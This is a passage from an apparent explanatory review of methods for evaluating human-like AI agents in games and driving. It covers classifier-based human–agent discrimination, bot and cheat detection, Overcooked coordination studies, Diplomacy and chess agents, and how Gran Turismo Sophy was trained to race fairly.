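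Eight seconds is too short to test the second of these. In that time, a simulated driver can be slightly too hesitant at every junction without causing a queue, or drift slowly towards the kerb without reaching it. The challenge also excludes anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, so a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van only if the Waymo car had already detected them. The test set covers about 99 hours of traffic, far too little for a realism score to be used to estimate how often an agent would cause a rare, serious crash. Some researchers therefore build simulators specifically to reproduce real crash rates.

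## Can a trained classifier separate agents from humans?

Researchers who compare statistics have to decide in advance what to count, and can miss a difference they didn't think of. A trained classifier can find differences by itself. It is a program, often a neural network, that takes in a recording and outputs the probability that a human made it. Researchers train it on recordings labelled "human" or "agent" and then count how often it labels new recordings correctly. *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling* (2020) used this method on simulated animals, and treated low accuracy as a sign that the simulation was good.

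The new recordings should come from people and agents whose recordings were not used in training. If four players supplied all the human recordings and one of them jumps at every corner, the classifier can learn to recognise that player. It will then score well on that player's other recordings without having learned anything about people in general.

### What accuracy reveals about the distance

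The accuracy of the best possible classifier depends directly on the total variation distance between human and agent behaviour. Suppose half the recordings come from people, who produce recording x with probability P(x), and half from an agent, which produces it with probability Q(x). The best classifier picks whichever source is more likely to have produced x, so its accuracy is

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)).

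The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so max(P, Q) = ½(P + Q) + ½|P − Q|. Added up over all recordings, P + Q comes to 2 and |P − Q| comes to twice the total variation distance d. Therefore

best accuracy = ½(1 + d) = ½ + d/2.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls this result folklore, and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a full proof.

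In the Minecraft example, people shelter on 90% of evenings and agent A always does, so the distance is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55%. The classifier reaches this accuracy by labeling the player "human" whenever the player mines and "agent" otherwise.

Longer recordings make the task easier. If people decide independently each evening, the chance that a person shelters ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the distance between ten-evening recordings is 0.65 and the best accuracy is 83%. A distance or an accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much behaviour each recording contains.

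A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance d, which is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, the distance is at least 0.70, allowing for chance in the test data. If it is right 50% of the time, the lower bound is zero, and a better classifier might still separate agents from humans. Even when the distance is too small for any classifier to separate them reliably, agents could still commit rare, harmful acts.

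If the recordings contain far more agents than people, a classifier can score well by always answering "agent". *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) avoids this by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of humans and the share of agents labelled correctly. The same formula holds for balanced accuracy. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) adds that calling a recording human whenever its probability of being human exceeds one half can miss a difference that another cutoff reveals.

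### The automated Navigation Turing Test

Devlin and colleagues trained classifiers to stand in for the people who judged their two reward-trained navigation agents, because asking people to judge every new version of an agent is slow and expensive.

The training data were 100 recordings from four human players and 198 from two saved versions of the agents. The test used the clips that the human judges had watched, which came from three other players and a different saved version. This is a fair test on new people but an easier one on new agents, since the training data included the same two kinds of agent.

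The six classifiers differed mainly in their input. Some received the game video or an image condensed from it, and one received an overhead picture of the route. The two that received only the character's position did best, picking the human in 85% of human–agent pairs on average. The others did so in 58% to 77% of pairs. Devlin and colleagues had expected video to work better because people judge by it, and they suggest that the image-based classifiers had learned details specific to the training recordings.

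The 85% is similar to the accuracy of individual human judges, but a majority vote of the judges was right on all 12 pairs.

The formula above doesn't apply to accuracy measured on pairs, because the classifier can find a giveaway in either clip. Suppose a share d of human clips contain something the agent never does, a share d of agent clips contain something people never do, and the remaining clips look the same. The total variation distance is then d. The classifier has to guess only when neither clip has a giveaway, which happens in (1 − d)² of pairs, and it guesses right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − (1 − d)²/2, which reaches 85% when d is about 0.45. The navigation result thus implies a distance of at least about 0.45, rather than the 0.70 the formula above would give, and this estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 pairs.

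The classifiers did badly at identifying the more human-like of two agents, a task that matters more to a developer than separating agents from humans. On the eight pairs that showed both agents, their choices matched those of the majority of human judges between 22.5% and 52.5% of the time, while chance would average 50%. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the result is plausible because the classifiers were trained only to separate people from agents, with no information about which differences people care about.

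### Why a fixed classifier makes a poor reward

Devlin and colleagues recommend against rewarding an agent for every recording that the classifier labels human, because the agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. The classifier learned to separate the recordings in its training data, so its output may be meaningless for movement unlike any of them. An agent that tries millions of movements and keeps whatever scores well can end up doing something that no person would. If the classifier received only positions, the agent could also shake the camera without lowering its reward.

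Adversarial imitation learning reduces this problem by training the classifier and the agent together, so the classifier learns from each new way the agent finds to fool it. Smid and colleagues used an adversarial reward to train agents to imitate individual Fire Emblem players. *DecompGAIL* (2025) applies the method to simulated drivers. In its examples of successful driving, the classifier's realism scores stay near 0.5, which means it can't distinguish the simulated driver from a real one. In one example, the simulated car turned at a junction where the recorded driver had gone straight, and its score fell only slightly, which is reasonable because a person could have done either.

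A score near 0.5 shows that one particular classifier can't tell the agent from humans, but another might still be able to. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* reports this problem in programs trained to imitate artificial data. Even when other measures rated the imitations as close to the original data, a simple classifier about the same size as the one used in training could accurately tell them apart. Researchers who train an agent against a classifier should therefore test it with a different one that wasn't used in training.

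### Recognising bots in a tactical game

Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a classifier on Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a game in which two players take turns commanding up to four soldiers each. The bots choose orders with hand-written scoring rules and work out the details by simulating possible moves. They did not learn from human play.

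The data came from 93,195 matches, of which 89,667 were between two bots, 2,190 between a bot and a person, and 1,338 between two people. The classifier received up to 250 successive states of each match in two forms:

- six map layers, showing obstacles, rooftops, teleporters, control points and the health of both sides' soldiers
- ten running totals for each player, such as damage dealt, grenades used and damage to the player's own side

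A convolutional network, which finds patterns in images, processed the maps. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one state to the next, tracked changes in the maps and totals.

The classifier found 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it called human were human. Świechowski and Ślęzak report an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines these two kinds of percentage into one score for each group, and 0.92 is the average for humans and bots. These figures imply a score of about 0.84 for humans and almost 1 for bots.

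The paper reports no plain accuracy for this network. If the network judged each player in each match separately, the figures imply an accuracy of about 99%, but always answering "bot" would have been right 97% of the time. The balanced accuracy of about 90% is more informative, and it implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between these bots and people.

An earlier classifier, which used 20 summary figures per match, had an F1 score of 0.58 and an accuracy of 68%. It was trained on only 800 matches, so the improvement isn't due only to the new network's design. In the new study, running totals of what the players had done gave an F1 score of 0.88 on their own, while maps of where their soldiers stood gave 0.59, so the players' actions were evidently more useful for telling bots from humans. Damage to one's own side may be one clue, since Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a bot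 that won by shooting through its own soldier to hit the last enemy, which people rarely do.

The researchers repeatedly trained the network on four fifths of the matches and tested it on the rest, but they don't say whether they kept each person's matches together. The same people may therefore appear in both the training and test matches, and the bots in both certainly share a design. The result shows that a classifier can recognise this bot, but it is weaker evidence about how the classifier would handle a new bot and no evidence about agents trained on human play.

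### Do classifiers beat human judges?

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) compared human and machine judges on a much larger scale, outside games. It ran 25,650 Turing-style trials with 1,126 human judges. The answers came from people and from existing AI models, including GPT-3 and five image-captioning systems, four of which had trained on human-written captions.

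Most of the machine judges were support vector machines, simple classifiers that turn each answer into a list of numbers and fit the boundary that best separates human answers from machine ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Human judges | Machine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 57% | 78% |
| Holding a conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Naming three things in a picture | 58% | 81% |
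| Moving the eyes over a picture | 57% | 80% |

Machine judges also did better than people at judging word associations, but people did better at judging answers that named a picture's main colour. The machine judge for captions never received the pictures, so it must have relied on wording alone. The one for conversations received single sentences, while people read whole exchanges. In conversation, the chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to identify as a machine and the easiest for the classifier.

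Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the machine judges' lead, because only the classifiers had trained on labelled answers. Accuracy also fell when a classifier judged output from a model missing from its training data. In that test, machine judges still beat people on captions and word association but did slightly worse on conversations. The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The study is still good evidence that an imitation can fool most people while leaving patterns that a simple program can find.

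### Finding bots in online games

In live online games, bots collect items around the clock for their owners to sell, and some players cheat with software that aims for them. The company running the game wants to detect and remove both without banning honest players, who are usually the large majority.

*Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to detect software that aims for the player in Counter-Strike. A decision tree, which sorts play by a series of yes-or-no questions, had an accuracy of 96.2% and wrongly flagged 2.68% of honest play. A neural network that follows play over time had an accuracy of 88.6% but wrongly flagged 0.97% of honest play. Dhinge and colleagues prefer the network despite its lower accuracy.

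If their test had equal numbers of honest and cheating examples, these figures would mean that the network caught about 78% of cheating and the tree 95%. Now suppose the same rates apply to 100,000 players, of whom 1,000 cheat:

| | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters flagged | 780 | 950 |
| Honest players flagged | 960 | 2,653 |
| Share of flagged players who cheat | 45% | 26% |

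Most of the players flagged by either detector are innocent. In general, if a share π of players cheat and the detector flags a share r of cheaters and f of honest players, the share of flagged players who cheat is

rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

If one player in 1,000 cheats instead of one in 100, the share of flagged players who are cheaters falls to 7% for the network and 3% for the tree, even though neither detector has changed. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this problem to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a positive result without considering how rare the thing being detected is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share for a range of base rates, because developers rarely know the true rate.

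The same thing happens in real test data. One version of the detector in *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) correctly flagged 548 cheaters and wrongly flagged 1,235 honest players. Its accuracy was 82.6%, lower than the 90.2% it would have scored by labeling every player honest.

Checking a player repeatedly makes a false accusation more likely. Dhinge and colleagues' network classifies sequences of 128 game updates, about a second of play. If it wrongly flags 0.97% of honest players' sequences, and the errors are independent, it will flag 62% of honest players at least once in 100 sequences.

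Developers can instead require several suspicious moments before flagging a player. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) places decoys in a shooter and flags a player only after a set number of abnormal reactions in one match. With 20 decoys and a 1% error rate at each, a threshold of three would reduce false accusations to about one in every 1,000 matches an honest player plays. This assumes that errors are independent, but an honest player with an unusual style might react oddly to every decoy, and adding more decoys would not help that player.

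*A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the game company NC runs on large online role-playing games. The system looks for groups of four or more characters that move together for long periods, because one person can hardly control that many by hand. It doesn't test whether a single character moves like a person, so it could catch bots with perfectly human movements if they all made the same ones, but it would miss a bot working alone.

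In one game, the system put about 1,800 of 44,469 characters into such groups, and 91% of the groups met the company's own criteria for bots. In another game, 85% did. A looser setting found about three times as many characters, but the shares that met the criteria fell to 84% and 80%. Kim and colleagues nearly always use the strict setting and send the groups to human reviewers instead of banning them automatically, since the company may have to show an accused player the evidence. One of the games has a built-in mode that hunts monsters for the player, so an honest player's character can wander around one spot for hours, much like a bot's.

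Public accusations can also do harm. After the chess player Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz games, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik hinted that the streak was too unlikely to be honest. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) recounts that Chess.com found no cheating in nearly two thousand reports on his games, and that a later statistical analysis put the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6%.

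Developers of live games also lack reliable labels. *AntiCheatPT* (2025) reviewed a sample of Counter-Strike matches, each with at least one officially banned player. About 93% of the banned players had cheated, but only 25% of the cheaters had been banned. A classifier trained on these bans would learn from many cheaters labelled as honest.

Cheaters and bot makers also adapt, unlike the agents in a laboratory test. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2025) reports that new movement patterns appear daily, and NC does not disclose the criteria it uses to confirm bots. *GAN-Aimbots* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2022) reports that aiming assistance trained on human data escaped both automatic and manual checks.

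A classifier can mistake a new kind of agent for a human even when the agent makes no attempt to evade detection. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested web-browsing detectors trained only on data from people and older bots. Two of them labelled 34.5% and 39.1% of newer AI agents as human. When the researchers added such agents to the training data, the first of these detectors recognised them almost perfectly. The agents had passed as human because they were unlike the older bots, and the detectors could only choose between human and bot.

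## Can people work with the agent as a partner?

An agent can look human in a recording and still be hard to work with. A judge or classifier that works from a recording can't change the agent's next move, but in a shared game the other player reacts to the agent, and the agent has to deal with that reaction.

Much of the research on this question uses Overcooked, a cooking video game. In the research version, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn the same reward for each delivery, so neither gains by getting in the other's way.

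In one kitchen, the floor forms a ring around a central counter. Clockwise and anticlockwise routes work equally well, as long as both cooks go the same way. An arbitrary choice like this, which works only if both partners make it, is called a convention.

Suppose half of people go clockwise and half go anticlockwise. An agent that picks a direction at random at the start of each game matches this split. But if it then never changes direction, in half of its games it will go the opposite way from a partner who has settled on a direction, and block them. A person would probably notice the problem and turn round. Playing a few games with the agent would reveal this difference, which counting directions would miss.

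Self-play makes the problem worse because copies of one agent always share the same conventions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the research version of Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) and found that self-play agents did worse with people than with copies of themselves.

Agents can have the same trouble with each other. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen, using the same method but different random seeds. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent paired with a copy of itself scored 287 points on average, or about 14 soups. An agent paired with one of the other nine scored 41 points, or about two soups. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass supplies to the other, the score fell from 200 to 10. In a third kitchen it hardly changed (500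 and 499), so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared self-play agents standing in the same corner of the ring-shaped kitchen, each holding an onion. Some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

### Do high-scoring partners also get good ratings?

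Several recent studies paired agents with people and collected both scores and ratings. The leading agents learned from rewards rather than by imitating people, and practised with copies of themselves or other simulated partners. The studies are useful examples of how to test a partner, but they don't show how well imitation-trained agents work with people.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained an agent called GOAT with partners it found difficult. A search program looked for simulated partners with high regret, defined as

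regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent.

A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with the agent or with a copy of itself, so its regret is zero. The search therefore favours partners that can cooperate but that the agent plays badly with.

Forty people recruited online each played six rounds, each with a different agent, in random order. In a kitchen where players could make soup from onions or tomatoes, people paired with GOAT scored 38% higher than people paired with the best earlier agent. In the other kitchen, GOAT did not differ significantly from two of the five other agents. Chaudhary and colleagues call these three agents statistically equivalent there without having run an equivalence test, which is the mistake Lakens warns about.

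Their significance tests also seem to overstate the evidence. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which would require a gap of more than a thousand standard errors if each person contributed one score per agent. The test probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent.

Participants also rated whether each agent adapted to them, acted like a human and was frustrating. Chaudhary and colleagues say GOAT seemed more adaptable than the other agents in the harder kitchen and about as frustrating. On human-likeness, they say only that people saw GOAT as more confident in the harder kitchen, which is not the same as seeming human. They report no ratings of enjoyment or consistency.

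Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, who played one short game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. The researchers' own agent, CECP, had trained in thousands of randomly generated kitchens with partners at early, middle and late stages of training. Unlike four of the other five agents, it had never trained in the test kitchens. Teams with CECP still scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent.

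Participants in that study rated all the qualities of interest here, including enjoyment, consistency and human-likeness. Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage for CECP only in adapting to the player, staying out of the way and not being frustrating, and they do not claim that the best teammate also seemed the most human.

Kang and colleagues had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, covering seven agents in five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The researchers' agent, SBC, had trained with partners that each avoided certain situations and so had to find other ways to do the job. SBC had the highest team score in all five kitchens, and people rated it highest for team coordination.

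SBC also had the fewest collisions per delivery, but this is partly because it scored higher. If two teams each have ten collisions, and one delivers five soups while the other delivers ten, the second has half as many collisions per delivery. Collisions per minute would depend less on the score.

### Enjoyment can change while the score stays the same

If people simply like whichever partner helps them score, enjoyment ratings add little information beyond the score. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested this in *Controllable Complementarity* with an agent whose habits people could adjust. During training, the agent received random extra rewards or penalties for jobs such as delivering dishes or putting onions in the pot. It could see the current settings, so it learned to behave differently under different ones.

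In a first experiment, 59 people compared this agent, with its settings at neutral, to a plain self-play agent. They preferred the first agent in the four kitchens where it scored higher, but not in the fifth.

In a second experiment, 116 people played with the agent under three conditions. In the first they chose its settings, in the second they saw the settings but could not change them, and in the third the settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each of the first two conditions changed the ratings compared with hidden settings, after accounting for the team's score, the kitchen and the settings themselves.

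| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Adjustable settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Being able to choose the settings increased enjoyment slightly more than delivering one extra dish did. Seeing the settings made the agent seem much more predictable, but not detectably more enjoyable. So enjoyment, predictability and team score don't always rise together, though they often do.

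The next table compares what the studies found for the leading agent or condition.

| | Team score | Enjoyment | Human-like | Consistent or predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, 40 people | best in one of two kitchens | no rating reported | rated, no clear advantage claimed | no rating reported |
| CECP, 73 people | best | rated, no advantage claimed | rated, no advantage claimed | rated, no advantage claimed |
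| SBC, 40 people | best in all five kitchens | no rating reported | no rating reported | no rating reported |
| Adjustable agent, 116 people | held constant in the analysis | higher | no rating reported | higher |

Team scores mostly agree with ratings of how well the agent adapts or coordinates. This is partly expected, since people who have just done well with a partner may rate everything about it more highly. It is still unclear whether people find the best teammates the most human-like.

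### Cloned humans as stand-in partners

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a cloned human instead, which is a policy trained by behaviour cloning on recorded human games. Unlike the replayed human drivers in traffic tests, a cloned human can respond to what the agent does. But it cannot adapt to an agent over several games, and it may behave strangely in situations missing from the recordings.

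Clones used for testing can be trained on very few recorded games. Zhang and colleagues split the games that Carroll and colleagues had collected into two sets, and trained their test clones on five games for each kitchen except one, where they used three. Five games are unlikely to include every common way of dividing up the work. A clone trained on so few games may also play badly, which favours agents that can do most of the job alone.

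Tests with clones still identified the best agent fairly well. In Kang and colleagues' study, SBC came first in all five kitchens, both with clones and with people. CECP also came first with both. GOAT's results matched less well. With clones, it scored significantly higher than four rivals in both kitchens, but with people it had no significant lead over two of them in one kitchen. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that those agents were already close to the highest possible score there. Testing with clones could also have exaggerated GOAT's lead.

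Cloned partners are useful for choosing which agents to test with people, because researchers can run thousands of games with them. They are less reliable for predicting how big an advantage people would notice, and they cannot be used to measure how enjoyable an agent is.

### How people's adaptation can hide an agent's faults

In most of these studies, people played only one or a few short games with each agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), people played 20 rounds with the same partner. Excluding inactive participants, 23 people played with a self-play agent and 18 pairs of people played with each other.

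The pairs of people improved steadily. The human–agent teams' scores did not change significantly, but the people in them made a larger share of the deliveries over time. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that these people were probably learning too, but that the agent could do most of the job by itself, so their improvement hardly affected the score.

Similarly, in their volleyball game, rallies between a person and an agent lasted longer than rallies between two people. The researchers attributed this to the agent's skill at returning the ball. A joint score can therefore mostly reflect the stronger player's skill.

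People can also hide an agent's faults by adapting to it. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise and never makes way. A new partner who prefers to go anticlockwise loses three soups in the first round, one in the second and none after that, because they have learned to follow the agent. The average loss over 20 rounds is only 0.2 soups per round, but the agent has not improved, and the next person who prefers to go anticlockwise will have the same trouble.

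McDonald and Gonzalez did not test whether people were covering for faults in this way. Their participants may have taken over deliveries because they liked making them. The study was small, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The researchers present the study as a demonstration of their software.

To find hidden faults, researchers could report the first round separately and give the agent a new partner every few rounds. They could also compare how people behave with the agent and with another person. If people wait, step aside or redo work much more often with the agent, the team's score overstates how good a partner the agent is.

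### Agents based on human play

The board game Diplomacy offers a test of agents that did learn from people. Its seven players compete for control of Europe but often need each other's help to take territory. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. An agent that uses unfamiliar conventions may struggle to find allies.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe agents for this game in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The agents learned by self-play while staying close to a policy that imitated human players. In its simplest form, the method chooses the policy π that maximises

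expected value − λ · KL(π ‖ h),

where h is the imitation policy and λ sets how strongly it holds the agent back. If an action a has expected value Q(a), the solution is

π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people in some position support a neighbour 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, and the agent expects attacking to earn one more point than supporting. With λ = 5, the agent attacks 23% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 1 it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it attacks 93% of the time.

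The divergence here is measured from agent to human, the opposite direction to the penalty in Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents. The agent will never play a move to which the imitation policy assigns zero probability, however valuable the move seems.

In a Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. They ranked first and third under a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength. This is good evidence that an agent anchored to human play can succeed among people, but weaker evidence that it is a good partner, because a Diplomacy player can win by helping an ally or by betraying one at the right moment.

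In chess the agent is an opponent rather than a partner, but people can still choose whether to play it again. Tang and colleagues used that choice to compare Maia-2 with the original Maia, both of which learned to predict human moves. When people on Lichess challenged the bot, a random draw decided which version they faced, so any difference in how often they played again can't be due to one version attracting keener players.

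People asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3% after playing the original. Tang and colleagues conclude that better move prediction did not make the bot less engaging and may have made it slightly more engaging. Researchers would need about 47,000 independent rematch decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.9 percentage points.

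A rematch rate measures what people do, so it doesn't depend on what they mean by "enjoyable". But people may choose a rematch because they enjoyed the game, want revenge or expect an easy win. The rate also doesn't show whether Maia-2 seemed more human.

### Can partners forecast the agent's next action?

Good teammates anticipate each other. If a cook expects the agent to fetch a dish, the cook can fetch an onion instead. Researchers can measure an agent's predictability directly by pausing the game, asking people what the agent will do next and checking their answers.

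None of the Overcooked studies above reports doing this. McDonald and Gonzalez asked people whether the agent seemed predictable, and noted in 2025 that little empirical work had examined how an agent's predictability affects a team's results. They also found that people often encouraged the agent to do one job and discouraged it from another, even when other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez read this as a possible preference for predictability, but people may also have wanted a particular job for themselves.

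People's sense that the agent is predictable does not show that they can forecast what it will do. In the same study, the agent always followed random settings, but it seemed much more predictable when people could see them. Seeing the settings may have improved people's forecasts, or it may only have made them more confident.

An agent can behave consistently and still be unpredictable to a new partner. If it always walks clockwise, a partner who expects it to walk counterclockwise will be wrong.

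Zhang and colleagues measured how well the agent CECP predicts people's moves. CECP learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers worked out which partner move each prediction implied. It predicted people's moves better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. This may help the agent adapt to people, but it doesn't show whether people can anticipate the agent.

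A direct test could ask people for probabilities, which would separate two reasons for bad forecasts. Suppose the agent goes clockwise with probability 0.9, but its partner gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Scored by the negative log-probability that behaviour cloning also uses, the forecast has an average penalty of

−0.9 ln 0.5 − 0.1 ln 0.5 = 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368.

The 0.325 comes from the agent's own randomness, so even someone who knew its policy exactly could not avoid it. The 0.368 is the KL divergence from the agent's true probabilities to the partner's forecast. It measures how much the partner has misunderstood the agent, and practice can reduce it.

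This also shows how imitation might help. If people expect an agent to act like a person and it does, the second part will be small from the first game. But if people vary a lot, an agent that copies them perfectly will also vary, and its partners will often guess wrong about what it will do.

The test would also have to focus on moments when the agent has a real choice. Where most actions repeat the previous one, as in the *Game-TARS* recordings, someone could usually be right by always guessing a repeat, without understanding the player. Participants should also predict a human partner's actions in the same kitchen, for comparison. Predicting the agent correctly 60% of the time would be a poor result if they reached 85% with a person, but a good one if they reached only 55%.

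## Does the agent keep to the rules of fair and courteous play?

Getting in the way loses both players points in a cooking game, but it can help a driver win a race, so people also judge a racing opponent by whether it races fairly. Racing drivers are expected to leave room for a car alongside, avoid hitting anyone, and not gain time by cutting corners. They may block a car behind them, but only within limits. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The one-motion rule lets a defending driver move sideways once to block an attacker, but not keep swerving. The enough-space rule forbids the defender to cut across an attacker who is passing along the edge of the track.

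Written rules leave many cases open. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that a little accidental contact between cars is common and acceptable. Human judges called stewards therefore review each incident and decide whether anyone deserves a penalty. They consider context, such as how the contact affected the cars. People can apply this standard even though they can't fully write it down, which makes it hard to train an agent to meet it.

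### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned its manners

Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy to race against top players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game. Sophy learned by trial and error, without human demonstrations. It earned reward for moving along the track and gaining ground on nearby cars, and lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and touching other cars.

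Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's own website that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to make the agent sporting without making it too aggressive or too timid. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team ran into both problems.

The first agents lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. They braked too readily near other cars and gave way when anyone approached. When the researchers made the penalty very large, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

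The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game recorded contact but not who was at fault, and the researchers had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to decide, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules for blame by hand. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without losing reward. A week before the first match against champions, the agents were ramming opponents out of the way and blocking too aggressively. The expert players who tested them warned that the agents would be thrown out of a real event.

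The final reward combined three penalties:

- a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, regardless of fault
- a penalty for running into a car ahead, proportional to the square of the difference in velocity, so that a collision at five times the difference costs 25 times as much
- on the fastest track, Sarthe, a further fixed penalty for collisions the agent probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight

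The fixed penalty closed the loopholes, and the other two let the team punish bad driving more heavily without making the agent too cautious around other cars. By then the agent was also better at driving close to others, so it could avoid contact without backing off.

Sophy's conduct also depended on its training opponents. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, using the same penalties. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced Sophy. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from all other cars and raced poorly. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents had the best results for both score and conduct.

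Corner cutting needed its own penalty. When the agent left the track, it earned no reward for progress made off the track and received a penalty that rose with its speed. In solo driving, 98% of laps stayed within the track limits with this penalty and 90% without it.

People still shaped Sophy's conduct, even though it never copied them. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, which the team first filtered by speed and collisions. A committee then reviewed the results and videos. Test drivers raced the last few candidates, and people picked one they were happy to race against. The final agent's politeness therefore depended on this selection as well as on the reward.

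### What changed between the two matches

Four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best players in July 2021 and lost by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes the main faults that the team found after the first match. One car spun because it switched between two policies in the middle of a corner, others drove too slowly when an opponent was still 40 to 80 metres ahead, and one braked when a human driver came up to pass it. These faults had little to do with rudeness. The team replaced the two policies with one, added practice at catching distant cars, trained the agent against stronger but well-behaved opponents, and added a test that screened out timid agents.

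The stewards' decisions don't show that Sophy drove more courteously as its results improved. In July, the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human champions received one penalty. In October, at Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the champions received one penalty and two warnings. In total, the agents received four of the six penalties. If each penalty were equally likely to go to either team, the agents would receive at least four about a third of the time. Six penalties are too few to show whether Sophy drove less fairly than the champions or just as fairly.

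Versions of the October agent trained without some of the collision penalties provide better evidence. They were noticeably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The penalties therefore improved Sophy's conduct, though this doesn't show how its conduct compares with people's.

The start at Sarthe remained difficult. Eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, a tight pair of bends in opposite directions. Eight copies of Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when people were in the race. For the rematch, the team used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres, chosen because test drivers found its starts acceptable. Even so, the leading Sophy collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place before recovering to win.

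### Using contact time in place of a steward

Stewards and test drivers can review only a limited number of races. Two later projects used a simpler measure, the total time the agent's car spends touching other cars.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that drives using a small forward-facing camera image and readings from its own car. Like Sophy, it learned from reward. It started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. From each training run, the researchers picked the saved version with the largest winning margin, provided its contact time was lower than the worst they had recorded for a human champion, who drove three races on each track. Staying well below that limit gave a version no advantage in the selection.

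The agent beat the champion's winning margin on two tracks. At Sarthe it beat most of the champion's results but also spent more time in contact than the champion did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the game, since most collisions happen at the first corner and races with identical starts can unfold differently. A version of the agent can also stay within the limit in a lucky set of races and then do worse over the 500 races of the final test.

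The agent's reward penalised contact but did not rule it out. The agent earned 1 point per metre of progress and 3 points per metre gained on a nearby rival. For contact, it lost 6 points plus half the square of the difference in speed. If speeds are in metres per second, a brief touch at a difference of 2 loses 6 + 0.5 × 2² = 8 points, while gaining three metres on one rival earns 9. A gentle nudge that gains three metres can therefore increase the total reward, but a collision at a difference of 10, which loses 56 points, rarely would.

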